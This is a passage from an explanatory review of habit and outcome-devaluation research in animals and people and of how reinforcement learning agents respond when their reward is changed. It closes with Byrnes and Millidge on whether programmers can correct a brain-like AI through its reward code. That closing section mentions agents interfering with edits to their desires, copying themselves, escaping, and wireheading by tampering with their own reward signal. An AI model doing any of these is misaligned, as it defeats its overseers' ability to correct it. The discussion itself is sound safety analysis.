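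The scoring method could also misclassify people who pressed slowly. Someone who presses once every five seconds for each reward and then never presses for the devalued one scores only 0.2, close to the score for no adjustment at all. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found that the analysis had placed some people in the insensitive group although they never pressed for the devalued reward during the test.

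These results give good reason to doubt that two thirds of people form a habit in a day, but they are weaker evidence that the people who kept pressing in the food studies were pursuing a goal. A rank correlation of 0.32 means one ranking accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the other, and for the older studies the figures are 4% and 8%. Ratings are imprecise, so the true relation may be stronger, but most of the variation between people remains unexplained.

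Switching from food to money changed people's reason to stop pressing, as well as how well the devaluation worked. Losing money is a better reason to stop than being full, so it may have led people to override a habit that they would have followed in the food task. A group that worked for money with a milder devaluation would have helped to separate these explanations, as would a group that worked for food and ate until full. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't have the food group. They also accept that a self-paced test gives people time to suppress a habit, so their experiment can't rule out that one had formed.

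Weak devaluation also doesn't easily explain Tricomi's original finding. It could make both groups keep pressing, but only one did, even though both reported similar drops in liking. Chance in a small sample, or the timing of the instructions, seems a more likely explanation.

### Old responses under time pressure

If people can suppress a habit when they have time to think, the habit should appear when they have to respond quickly. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) tested this by making people respond before they were ready. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* (Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the experiment. Participants learned which of four keys to press for each of four images. One group practiced for 4,000 trials over four days, while the other stopped after learning the pairs, which took about 40 trials. The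 experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the images.

Participants had to press a key in time with the last of four tones, and the image appeared at varying times before that tone. When they had little time to prepare, participants who had practiced for four days pressed the old key more often than those who had practiced less. When they had more than 600 milliseconds, the groups did not differ. The four-day group evidently still tended to press the old key but could override that tendency with enough time to prepare.

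This is the clearest evidence that practice builds something like a stimulus-response link in people. However, the experimenters changed which response was correct without changing the value of the outcomes, so the experiment doesn't show that a practiced response persists after its reward has become worthless.

Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, compared devaluing an outcome with switching the correct responses. Two groups, of 29 and 28 people, had the same training of 1,440 trials over six days, choosing between two responses to earn points and pictures of faces or landscapes. One group then learned that one kind of picture had lost its value and that they should withhold the responses that produced it. The other group learned that the correct responses to two of the four signals had switched. Both groups had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare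 each response.

After the switch, people who had less than half a second to respond chose correctly on 64% of the changed trials and 89% of the unchanged ones. People made the old responses 28 percentage points less often when they had more than 1.1 seconds. Time made much less difference after devaluation. Even when people had the least time, they withheld about 83% of their responses to the devalued signals.

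The researchers calculated a habit index for each task to allow for a general reluctance to press. The index is higher when people treat changed and unchanged trials alike. Between the shortest and longest preparation times, it fell from 0.50 to about 0.10 after the switch, but only from 0.38 to 0.32 after devaluation. Doing nothing is the correct response to a devalued signal, but hurried people may also do nothing by default, so a devaluation test under time pressure can hide a habit that a test with two competing responses would reveal.

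Many of the remaining errors after devaluation may have had nothing to do with habit. People's knowledge of which signal led to which picture fell from 93% correct at the start of training to 79% at the end. Those who knew less tended to have a higher habit index, although this was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded two people who had apparently done the opposite of the instructions. Participants could have earned every point in training without noticing the pictures, because they only needed to know which response was correct. Rafei and colleagues also had no briefly trained group, so their experiment doesn't show how much of either effect came from practice.

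Reaction times provide better evidence that practice affects how people respond to devalued outcomes. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an experiment by Luque and colleagues in which people had to give a different response when an outcome lost its value. Even their correct responses were slower than those for outcomes that had kept their value. The delay grew with training, but only under time pressure. This delay may not measure the same thing as Hardwick's errors, though, because a later study measured both in the same people and found no correlation.

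Other tasks give mixed results on practice. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), people with long training made more slips when they responded quickly (p = 0.011), and did so again in a simpler version of the task (p = 0.020). *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) gave people 600 milliseconds to respond. Models in which a habit's strength depends on the number of repetitions fitted their choices better than models in which it stays constant. At least half of the participants also seemed to adjust the habit's influence according to whether it helped or hindered them.

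### Slips that need little practice

Wood and Mitchell (2025), in *Action Slips*, studied errors that appear almost at once. Students learned to earn jellybean points by moving a joystick one way when the screen turned green, and Pringles points by moving it the other way when the screen turned blue. In the test, a picture of one food showed which points were available, and the screen color signaled only *when* to move. On some trials the color had been paired with the movement that earned that food, and on others with the opposite movement.

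People made more errors when the color and the food conflicted (p < 0.001). But this effect was not significantly larger in the 66 people who trained for 240 trials than in the 66 who trained for 24 (p = 0.32), and the data were about five times as likely if the amount of training made no difference as if it did. Because the errors appeared after only 24 trials, it is hard to describe them as the result of a habit built by long repetition.

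In a separate experiment with 62 people, Wood and Mitchell showed both foods and crossed out the one that no longer earned points. This design is closer to a standard devaluation test, and the effect of the conflicting color was no longer significant (p = 0.08). They suggest that showing the worthless food next to the valuable one made the goal easier to keep in mind. In both experiments they excluded anyone who scored below 80% in the test, because those people might have misunderstood the instructions. This could also have excluded the people with the strongest habits.

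### What still rests on rats

Practiced responses interfere with people's choices when time is short, and Hardwick's experiment shows that long practice can make this worse. There is much less evidence for the stronger claim that practice alone can make people keep working for a reward they no longer want. That claim rests on Tricomi's experiment with 31 participants, and several larger studies have failed to replicate the result. Much of the claim's appeal comes from the experiments with rats.

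Few of the human experiments copied the conditions under which rats become insensitive to devaluation, so the failures to produce habits in people don't show that rats and people differ. Tricomi's task trained two responses for two foods, and rats trained that way usually stay sensitive to devaluation. De Wit and colleagues recommend training a single response for a single reward and giving people a second task at the same time, to leave them less attention for their goals.

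Three days may also be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new everyday habit, with a range from 18 to 254. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) reports that longer training produced habits in a new self-paced task. The paper attributes earlier failures to induce them partly to unfamiliar laboratory settings and to training packed into a few long sessions. Adams's rats became insensitive to devaluation when the same number of presses was spread over more days.

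The closest everyday parallel to the rat experiments is a field experiment in a cinema, described by de Wit and colleagues. People with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the movies ate more of it than others did, even when it was stale. In a meeting room, the strength of their habit made no difference, much as overtrained rats become sensitive to devaluation again in a new box. But the researchers had not created the habit, so habitual popcorn eaters may differ from others in more than practice. Participants could also taste the popcorn as they ate, which an extinction test would have prevented.

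## What happens when the reward changes for a trained artificial agent?

Experimenters have to infer what a rat has stored from its behavior, but researchers can read an artificial agent's stored numbers, switch off its learning during a test, and see where its code uses the reward function. Where the design uses the reward function determines what editing that function can change before the agent has any new experience.

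### Where the reward function sits

Some planners call the reward function directly. PETS, a 2018 planning program, learns how its surroundings respond to its actions, but its designers supply the true reward function. It searches for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward. If a programmer edits the function, the next search uses the new version, so behavior can change at the next decision. But the edit doesn't improve the program's predictions, and an agent trained mostly on the way to one goal may predict poorly what happens on the way to another.

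AlphaZero, a program for chess and Go, also has access to the true reward, because it has the rules that decide who wins. But its search usually stops long before the end of a game, so it scores the unfinished positions with a value network trained on earlier games. If a programmer changed the rules so that a draw counted as a win, the search would apply the new rule only to games it could follow to the end, and would still score other positions with values learned under the old rule.

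MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, isn't given the rules of the game. It learns to predict rewards by training a network on the rewards it has received. PlaNet and Dreamer, which can learn to control simulated bodies from camera images, do the same. If someone edits the reward code, these predictions don't change until the agent collects new rewards and trains on them, much as a rat may need to eat pellets while full before it presses the lever less.

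Changing behavior through a new reward takes more steps in some of these programs than in others. PlaNet searches with its reward network whenever it acts, so correcting that network is enough. Dreamer acts from a policy, without searching, and uses its reward network to train that policy on imagined experience. After the reward network is corrected, the policy therefore has to be trained further with it.

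Many other programs use the reward function only to train a policy. PPO, a common model-free algorithm, works this way, and developers use similar methods to fine-tune language models. The trained policy runs without the reward function, so editing that function doesn't change the agent's behavior unless training resumes.

| Design | Example | What an edit changes at once | What still reflects the old reward |
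|---|---|---|---|
| Planner calls the reward function | PETS | Every new plan | Nothing, but predictions may be poor in unfamiliar places |
| Planner calls the reward function, then reads stored values | AlphaZero | Rewards within reach of the search | Value network |
| Planner uses a learned reward | PlaNet | Nothing | Reward network, stored experience |
| Planner uses a learned reward, then reads stored values | MuZero | Nothing | Reward and value networks, stored experience |
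| Learned reward trains a policy | Dreamer | Nothing | Reward and value networks, policy, stored experience |
| Reward function trains a policy | PPO | Nothing | Policy and any learned values |

Other agents take the importance of each objective as an input. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, describe agents that adapt their policy to the weights a user supplies. Changing these weights can alter behavior immediately, as with reward bases, but only for objectives the agent trained on.

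### The LoCA test

For agents that have to learn about a new reward, what matters is how far a little experience of it can spread. Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, built a test for this from the logic of experiments on animals and people. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation. The environment has two goals, and the test has three phases:

1. The first goal pays 4 and the second pays 2. The agent trains from starting points all over the environment until its learning has settled.
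2. The first goal now pays 1. The agent starts every attempt close to that goal, in a zone it can't leave, so it learns about the cut but sees nothing else.
3. The first goal still pays 1, but the agent again starts from anywhere.

The agent receives no signal that the phase has changed.

The cut changes the reward at only one goal, but it reverses the best route from almost every square. One version of the test uses a grid of 25 by 4 squares and a discount factor of 0.97. From a square 12 steps from both goals, the first goal is initially worth 4 × 0.97¹² ≈ 2.78 and the second 2 × 0.97¹² ≈ 1.39. After the cut, the first is worth only 1 × 0.97¹² ≈ 0.69. Both before and after the cut, one goal's reward is twice the other's, which makes up for as many as 22 extra steps. An agent that handles the change well must turn around in nearly every square, including those it hasn't visited since the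 cut.

Phase 2 serves the same purpose as devaluing food while the lever is out of reach. The agent learns that the goal has lost value, but never travels the whole route to the smaller reward. Because it does take the last few steps to the goal, it is more like a rat placed at an empty magazine than a rat made ill in another cage.

The researchers also freeze all learning whenever they evaluate the agent, which an extinction test can only approximate.

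In the 2020 version, van Seijen and colleagues evaluated agents only in phase 3. They measured the fraction *f* of evaluation runs in which the agent reached the second goal, and added up the shortfall:

regret = Σ (1 − *f*) × (training steps between evaluations)

For example, suppose an agent is evaluated every 1,000 training steps. If it reaches the second goal in none of its runs at the first evaluation, half at the next and all from then on, its regret is 1,000 + 500 = 1,500. An agent that turned around during phase 2 has a regret of 0.

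The table below gives some of the gridworld results, averaged over ten runs. The middle column is for agents that learned the changed task from scratch, without phases 1 and 2.

| Agent | Regret from scratch | Regret after phases 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (model-free) | 68.25 | 39.52 |
| Sarsa (model-free) | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Planning that updates only the current state | 10.25 | 1.72 |
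| Full planning | 7.29 | 0.00 |
| Full planning, with model learning slowed tenfold | 78.79 | 0.00 |

The slow planner had the highest regret of the five when it learned from scratch, but it headed for the right goal as soon as phase 3 began. So how fast an agent learns a task is a poor guide to how it will react when the reward changes.

Regrets above zero are harder to interpret. Neither Sarsa nor Q-learning plans, but Sarsa did much better because this version of it passes each reward back over many earlier steps at once. When the researchers made the grid ten times larger by adding irrelevant information, the planner that updated only the current state had a regret of 15.67, slightly worse than Sarsa's in the ordinary grid.

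### MuZero on a hill

Van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine must climb a hill. The first goal was at the top, and the second was to come almost to rest at the bottom. MuZero's best regret was about 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa, a model-free agent. MuZero adjusted faster than Sarsa, but its regret was still well above the zero that full planning should achieve.

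Searching five steps ahead instead of three lowered MuZero's regret when it learned from scratch, but not after phases 1 and 2. Making the search stray further from the agent's usual behavior didn't solve the problem either, and beyond a certain point it kept MuZero from learning the right policy. Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that MuZero's model is accurate mainly for action sequences close to those it usually takes, so errors grow when the search considers others.

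*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) identifies a likely cause in how MuZero trains its value network. After each search, MuZero stores an estimate of how good the current situation is. It later replays stretches of past experience and trains the value network on the rewards in each stretch plus the stored estimate for the situation at its end. During phase 2, the stored estimates for places far from the first goal all date from when that goal gave a reward of 4, and MuZero doesn't recalculate them. Replay therefore reinforces the old values, just as replaying an old memory of a full magazine would for a rat. Recomputing the estimates with the current model before each replay should remove this particular obstacle.

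### Three planners that look alike

Wan and colleagues changed the test to measure performance during phase 2, while the agent is still confined near the first goal. An agent passes if, in both phases, it comes close to the best possible average reward from starting points all over the environment. This is closer to an extinction test than the 2020 version, which also counted how quickly an agent relearned once it could travel again, something model-free agents can do too.

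They then compared three simple planners in the gridworld, where on a quarter of moves a random direction replaced the one the agent chose. All three learned a model of the grid and updated one stored value at each step. To choose an action, they looked ahead with the model and read the stored value of wherever they would end up. They differed in one respect each:

- The random-square planner predicted one step ahead and updated the value of a square picked at random from the whole grid.
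- The current-square planner also predicted one step ahead, but updated only the square it was in.
- The two-step planner updated random squares, but its model predicted where it would be after two steps, given only the first action.

In phase 1 the three performed about equally well. In phase 2 only the random-square planner turned toward the second goal.

The current-square planner failed because it was confined to the zone around the first goal, so it never updated the values of squares outside it. Essentially the same design had a regret of only 1.72 in 2020. It adjusts quickly once it can travel, but it can't prepare for the change.

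The two-step planner failed because its model had learned from phase 1, when the agent nearly always headed for the first goal, that any first step is followed by a step toward that goal. When the planner evaluates a step toward the second goal, it therefore predicts that the agent will turn back. The successor representation has the same weakness.

Both of these planners collected less reward in phase 2 than Sarsa, which doesn't plan. Sarsa kept going to the first goal and collected 1. The two planners mostly moved back and forth between the goals and collected nothing. The current-square planner probably did this because the new, lower values inside the zone turned it away at the edge, while the old values further out sent it back. Correcting some of an agent's stored values can therefore leave it with less reward, even under the new reward function, than correcting none.

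### PlaNet and DreamerV2

Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, the second version of Dreamer, on a simulated arm made of two connected bars. The agent saw the arm as a small color image and earned reward for every moment the arm's tip was on a target. The two targets were in opposite corners, with the same rewards as before and a one-way boundary around the first.

Both programs store their experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. The researchers tried keeping everything in the buffer when the reward changed. They also tried emptying it at the start of each phase and refilling it with 50 episodes of random movement, which is help that agents don't normally get in this test. Neither program adapted in phase 2 with either method, even with the best settings the researchers could find.

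DreamerV2's reward predictions showed why. With the old data kept, it overestimated the reward at the first target because it was still training on experiences in which the reward there was 4. When the old data was cleared, it correctly predicted the new reward of 1, but its predictions for the rest of the space were completely wrong. It had no data from elsewhere to train on, and neural networks tend to lose what they learned from data they no longer train on, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

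A short calculation shows how much old data is too much. A network that minimizes its squared error will predict the average of the rewards in its samples. If a share *p* of the samples from the first target are new, it predicts

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 4 = 4 − 3*p*

The prediction falls below 2, the reward at the other target, only when more than two thirds of the samples are new. With equal numbers of old and new samples, the prediction is 2.5, so the agent still prefers the target that has lost most of its value.

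When DreamerV2 kept its old data, it did poorly even in phase 3, and much longer training in that phase didn't stop it from going to the worse target. Rats usually do better, and stop pressing soon after the lever delivers the devalued food again.

Wan and colleagues sort these problems into four failure modes.

| Failure mode | Why the new reward doesn't change behavior | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
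| 1. Planning updates values only where the agent is | Values elsewhere still assume the old reward | Current-square planner; probably MuZero |
| 2. The model's predictions depend on the old policy | The planner can't foresee itself behaving differently | Two-step planner |
| 3. A large replay buffer keeps old data | Old and new rewards mix in the reward network | PlaNet and DreamerV2, data kept |
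| 4. A small replay buffer loses old data | The network forgets rewards and outcomes in places the agent no longer visits | PlaNet and DreamerV2, data cleared |

The first two problems come from how an agent plans and can occur even if it knows the new reward perfectly. The last two leave it with a wrong model of reward, so better planning wouldn't help. There is also a tradeoff between the last two, because enlarging the buffer to prevent forgetting keeps more outdated rewards in it.

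Wan and colleagues avoided all four in a simpler program based on linear Dyna, a version of Sutton's Dyna that doesn't use neural networks. Linear Dyna represents each situation by a few features out of many, so learning about one place barely affects its predictions for others. The original version failed on Mountain Car because it planned from artificial situations that never occur. When the researchers made it plan from remembered real situations instead, it came close to the best possible performance in phase 2, even when random actions replaced up to half of its choices. A version with neural networks also failed, and with longer training in phase 2 it completely forgot the reward at the second goal.

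### Forgetting only what is out of date

An ordinary replay buffer deletes its oldest data first, wherever it came from. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) instead had each new experience replace the oldest one from the same neighborhood. New experiences near the first goal then replace old ones from there, while experiences near the second goal stay in the buffer.

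The agent first learns which situations are neighbors. It moves at random for a while and trains a network to give similar codes to situations one action apart and different codes to the rest. The researchers then stop training this network. Whenever a new experience arrives, the agent looks for stored experiences with similar codes and deletes the oldest of them if there are already enough.

PlaNet and DreamerV2 needed a further adjustment because they learn from sequences of events. The researchers kept the old sequences but blanked out the outdated rewards, so the agent could still learn how the arm moves without relearning the target's old reward.

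With local forgetting, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural version of Dyna all came close to the best possible performance in phase 2. DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 1 at the first target and retained what it had learned about the second. With a large ordinary buffer, it predicted about 2.5 at the first target, the value expected from equal numbers of old and new samples. The local forgetting buffer was also much smaller, holding about 30,000 experiences on Mountain Car, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer.

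In a small grid, two large ordinary buffers also worked for a time. The agent performed almost perfectly while new data outnumbered the old rewards for the first goal and enough old data from elsewhere remained. Its performance fell once that old data was gone. A researcher who tested the agent only once could have concluded either that it adapts or that it doesn't, depending on when they ran the test.

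These environments were easy. Random movement was enough to visit every relevant place, only the rewards changed, and the arm needed about 25 actions on average to reach a target. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues warn that longer tasks would make planning harder, so DreamerV2 might need changes there too.

In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) divided the model as well as the data. Their agent groups situations by reward and learns a separate model for each group. When a reward doesn't fit any group, the agent treats this as a change, identifies which group the situation belongs to, deletes that group's old data and retrains only that group's model.

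Keeping three complete models tripled the memory and running time. A smaller version shares one network and separates only the final part that predicts reward, so it needs about as much memory and time as an ordinary agent. Both versions adapted much faster than agents with local forgetting. The advantage held when the rewards varied randomly around their averages, and when the area around the first goal also became slippery after the change.

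The method suits this test particularly well because LoCA has two rewarding places and no reward anywhere else. The agent settled on exactly three groups in every run. A reward that varied smoothly from place to place would not divide so clearly into groups. The method also depends on detecting the change, which would be harder if the reward drifted slowly.

Both repairs are for an agent that has to discover the change by itself. A programmer who edits the reward function knows what has changed, and could use the new function to recompute every stored reward, provided the stored data include everything the function needs. The reward network could then learn the new rewards even for places the agent never revisits. But the agent's values and policy would need further training on the corrected rewards.

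### Tests on newer agents

In their October 2026 review, Meinert and colleagues conclude from the LoCA results, now several years old, that an agent can learn a model, and even search with it, without being able to revise what has changed and keep what is still true. They also point out that the test is narrow, because it makes a single local change in reward and resets the environment after every attempt. They cite a comparison in which DreamerV3, the next version of Dreamer, largely forgot earlier Atari games as it learned new ones.

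Some methods for preventing such forgetting could interfere with a reward edit. Meinert and colleagues describe CORe3, an agent that learns to predict the reward for each of its earlier objectives. When an objective no longer supplies any reward, CORe3 uses its own prediction instead and keeps training toward that objective. This is useful if the agent will need the objective again, but the agent would also keep training toward an objective that a programmer had removed on purpose.

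The program PT-DQN stores each value as the sum of a slowly changing part and a fast correction. Its designers tested it in one uninterrupted run in which the rewards changed without warning. With this design, the correction can cancel the old value soon after the rewards change, while the slow part still contains much of it. The agent would then behave differently before it had unlearned the old value, which resembles Bouton's view that a habit suppresses earlier knowledge without erasing it.

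Recent experiments with DreamerV3 have often changed the agent's body or surroundings but not its reward. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) had the agent resume training if its errors in predicting observations or rewards moved more than three standard deviations from their recent average. After the researchers weakened one joint of a simulated walker, it was walking again within 10,000 steps, or about two minutes of simulated time.

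Changing the reward should trigger the same alarm, but only once the robot receives a reward that differs from its prediction. The robot also retrained only on data from after the change, which works if it still encounters all its usual situations, as a walking robot does. In phase 2 of LoCA, retraining this way would probably cause the same forgetting that Wan and colleagues saw when they cleared the buffer.

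Whether to discard old data also depends on how long the change lasts. In *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers weakened a simulated walker's movements either permanently or on and off. Favoring recent data helped DreamerV3 after the permanent change but hurt it when the original conditions kept returning. The same trade-off probably applies to rewards. Forgetting an old reward does little harm if the reward changes only once, but an agent whose reward rises and falls, as an animal's does with hunger, would have to relearn it every time.

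Agents can also prepare for changes in advance. Palafox and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second network to adjust an agent's model after seeing a few examples from a new environment. With only seconds of data, their method outperformed ordinary retraining in tests where the reward, the agent's body or the physics varied. But the new environment has to belong to the family of environments the agent practiced on, so the method may not work for kinds of changes the designers didn't anticipate.

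An agent that avoids a place won't discover that a penalty there is gone. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) tested DreamerV2 in a maze where a field of lava lay across a shortcut. When harmless lava became harmful, the agent soon ran into it and learned to go around. When harmful lava became safe, the agent never found the shortcut, because it had learned to stay away and so collected no data that could correct its model. PPO, which has no model, did find it. These results are averages over only three runs, but they suggest that adapting to the removal of a penalty can be harder than adapting to a new one.

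Even full retraining under a new reward may leave some of the old values in place. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained agents to pursue one kind of object and then another, and afterwards let them choose among objects in unfamiliar situations. The agents still favored features of the first goal, even those that played no part in the second stage of training. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more attractive, and the agents learned to value the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. An agent can therefore earn the new reward reliably in training by pursuing features the two goals share, yet prefer the old goal's features when it has to choose between them and the new goal's.

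## Would editing its reward function change what a brain-like AI wants?

PlaNet and DreamerV2 struggled when one reward changed in a world with two targets. Steven Byrnes asks how a far more capable agent of a similar kind, brain-like AGI, would behave. Brain-like AGI is artificial general intelligence that learns and reasons on principles similar to those of the human brain. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, an overview of a revised series of essays, Byrnes argues that the brain uses a kind of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented in software.

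*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an essay by Byrnes, describes an agent of this general type. It has three parts, each separate in the source code:

- A world model, which the agent learns from experience, predicts what will follow from its actions.
- Learned values predict how much reward a plan will bring, both immediately and in the long run.
- A reward function, which programmers write, produces the reward signal that trains the learned values.

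Byrnes uses "desire" for anything in the algorithm that leads the agent to choose one plan over another. In this sense, an agent wants tomatoes if its learned values favor plans that lead to tomatoes.

### Control through the reward code

Programmers would find it very hard to read a world model with millions of unlabeled entries, but they could read and rewrite the reward function. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that this small piece of code has a huge influence. AlphaZero gets a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing, and if the signs were swapped, training would produce a system that is very good at losing.

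David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, hope to use this influence to correct an agent's mistakes. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) proposes a reward function that combines measurements according to a user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, and the user's feedback would then adjust the combination. If an agent started making far too many paperclips, people's concern could lead to a change in its reward function before it used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton expect such trial and error to correct many bad reward functions, though they say it can't guarantee perfect alignment with what people want.

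Programmers already edit reward functions to change what agents do. In the video game Coast Runners, an agent learned to drive its boat in circles, collecting points, when its programmers wanted it to finish the race. They could reward progress along the course instead and retrain the agent. Byrnes agrees that this works well today.

In both of these examples, though, the reward function is edited before training. If someone swapped the signs of the rewards in a fully trained AlphaZero, its value network would still rate winning positions highly.

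Byrnes makes a broader objection in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). An agent that plans generally judges a plan by its learned values. The reward function applies only after the agent has carried out the plan, when the reward updates those values. Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses a highly addictive drug because their learned values rate taking it as bad, even though their brain's reward function would rate the drug highly. Some people with an addiction even take medicines such as disulfiram or naltrexone, which in effect edit their reward function to agree with their values.

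### Following one edit through the agent

Suppose a brain-like AI runs a greenhouse and gets a reward of 10 for each tomato it picks and nothing for peppers. After several seasons, it values healthy tomato seedlings because they lead to tomatoes, and it fills the watering tank every morning out of habit. Then the programmers swap the two rewards.

The next morning, the agent plans again. It correctly predicts that watering the seedlings will produce tomatoes, looks up its stored estimate of 10 for a tomato, and waters the seedlings. The edit has had no effect yet because, on Byrnes's definition, the agent can't query the reward function about hypothetical cases and can only observe the rewards it receives. A design that called the reward function during planning, as PETS does, would switch to peppers immediately if it could predict how to grow them.

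To correct its estimate of the outcome, the agent has to pick tomatoes and receive no reward. With a learning rate of 0.5, picking three tomatoes lowers the estimate from 10 to 1.25. The agent needn't have grown them itself, just as a rat can learn in a separate cage what pellets are worth. It may never learn that peppers now earn 10, because it has no reason to pick one. The programmers could instead recalculate the rewards in its stored memories and train it on those, but this would teach it about peppers only if it had picked some before.

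The correction may also change the value of the wrong thing. Byrnes suggests that a simple learning rule might adjust the value of whatever the agent is thinking about when it is surprised. If the agent is thinking about the north bed when a tomato earns nothing, it may come to value the north bed less and keep growing tomatoes in the south bed.

Even when an agent correctly estimates the value of tomatoes, the value it has stored for seedlings doesn't automatically change. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead would use the old value for seedlings and keep tending them until practice or replay lowered that value.

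Byrnes describes a form of replay in which the agent imagines a course of events, notices that its reward predictions and long-term values disagree, and changes one to match the other. This could lower the value of seedlings to match the agent's new, lower estimate for tomatoes. But if the agent trusted the old value of seedlings more, it could wrongly raise its estimate for tomatoes instead. Replay also can't begin the correction, because the agent's old estimates agree with one another until a new reward arrives.

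The habit of filling the tank every morning could outlast all these corrections. As with rats, the way to weaken it would depend on whether an out-of-date value or repetition alone maintains it. Byrnes's sketch has no separate system for such habits and counts even an irresistible urge for another cigarette as a desire. A more faithful copy of the brain might need a separate habit system.

Some edits would have no immediate effect on the agent's values. Suppose the programmers add a penalty of 100 for copying itself to another computer, which the agent has never done. Its rewards in the greenhouse still match its predictions, so the learning rule has no prediction error to correct. The penalty would affect its values only after it had made a copy. Byrnes makes the same point about plans to escape or tamper with the reward function, where an update after the event comes too late.

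### Why not just tell the agent?

An agent that can read could learn about the edit from a message and update its world model to include the fact that tomatoes earn no reward. But if it wants tomatoes, that fact doesn't make them less attractive. Byrnes compares this to a person who learns to want candy as a child and later learns that candy causes certain brain signals. Learning about the signals doesn't make the person want them, because the desire for candy already predicts the reward and leaves no prediction error to learn from.

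An agent that wanted reward for its own sake would instead plan to grow peppers once it believed the message. But it would also be drawn to any plan that produced reward without peppers, such as breaking into its own software and setting the reward signal as high as possible. AI researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which animals pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains.

Byrnes describes the resulting dilemma in *The technical alignment problem*, an essay last revised in January 2026. If an agent's learned values predicted reward perfectly, the agent would find wireheading very appealing. If they don't, the agent sometimes favors plans that would score badly under the reward function. Programmers therefore want the learned values to match their intentions, not simply to follow the reward function as closely as possible, because its code expresses those intentions imperfectly.

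### Does hunger show that values can change quickly?

Beren Millidge is more hopeful, because animals' goals change throughout the day without retraining. In *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, Millidge argues that this proves there are learning algorithms whose goals an outside system can adjust at any moment. In animals, that system is a set of fairly simple circuits in the hypothalamus. In an AI, it could be a program that reduces the importance of a goal once the agent has achieved enough of it, or stops the agent from acting when the agent is very unsure of its reward.

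Millidge's proposal, reward bases, is one candidate for such an algorithm. Another comes from Emo Todorov and collaborators, who between 2007 and 2012 identified a restricted class of tasks in which learned policies can be added together, so that a mixture of two policies is the best policy for the same mixture of their rewards. Millidge suspects that large neural networks are close enough to this mathematical ideal for similar mixing to work, but calls the evidence at large scales speculative.

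A commenter objected that many policies shouldn't be mixed. If one goal requires a driver to turn left at a junction and another requires turning right, averaging the two would send the car straight ahead, so the agent has to select one whole plan. Another commenter replied that the basal ganglia, a group of brain regions that includes the striatum, are thought to do this by letting one plan through and suppressing the others.

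Another objection in the same discussion is more serious for reward edits. Suppose a gambler has three slot machines whose odds sometimes change without warning. After each change, the gambler chooses badly until experience reveals the new odds. The gambler will make the same mistakes if the odds stay fixed but the machines give out food, friendship and rest, and the gambler's needs change without the gambler feeling it. In both cases it would help to have a signal of the change, such as an indicator light for the odds or a feeling of hunger for the needs.

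Hunger therefore shows that behavior can adapt quickly to a change the animal senses. But an agent doesn't sense an edit to its reward code. The programmers could give it an extra input that shows which version of the code is running, but it couldn't infer anything about tomatoes or peppers from a version number it had never seen.

### A layer that programmers can adjust directly

Byrnes also wants people to be able to change an AI's desires immediately, and compares this to steering a car, which is only safe if the wheels respond without delay. Byrnes suggests calculating how desirable a plan is in two layers. In the first, dozens of learned predictors each estimate one consequence of the plan, such as how much food it will lead to. In the second, a short piece of human-readable code combines those estimates. This design copies the process that Byrnes thinks led newly salt-deprived rats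 to like the salt lever.

Suppose the greenhouse agent's plan to water the tomato seedlings scores 0.9 for "leads to tomatoes" and 0 for "leads to peppers", and its plan to water the pepper seedlings scores the reverse. With weights of 10 for tomatoes and 0 for peppers, the plans have values of 9 and 0. If the programmers swap the weights, the values become 0 and 9 at the next decision. The tomato seedlings lose their value along with the tomatoes, because the agent recalculates how desirable the seedlings are from what they lead to.

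This works because the edited code takes part in every decision, whereas ordinary reward code only trains the values used in those decisions. But it works only if the agent learned what leads to peppers when peppers still brought no reward. If the programmers want to penalize something that no predictor covers, such as fertilizer running into a stream, they must first train a new predictor. And a learned predictor can be wrong about an unfamiliar plan, so a weight of −100 on "harms people" only deters plans that the agent predicts will harm people.

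Byrnes and Millidge want much the same thing, as Millidge says in the discussion, but they differ on how much to expect from the biology. Millidge thinks that reinforcement learning may prove fairly controllable, and that such outer programs could steer even very powerful agents. Byrnes calls the two-layer design generally promising but has no specific plan for it, and expects a capable agent to interfere with whatever edits its desires unless its makers prevent this. Millidge's evidence is strongest for a few needs that animals have had throughout their evolution, and has little bearing on goals that programmers invent later.

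### Other differences between a meal and a code edit

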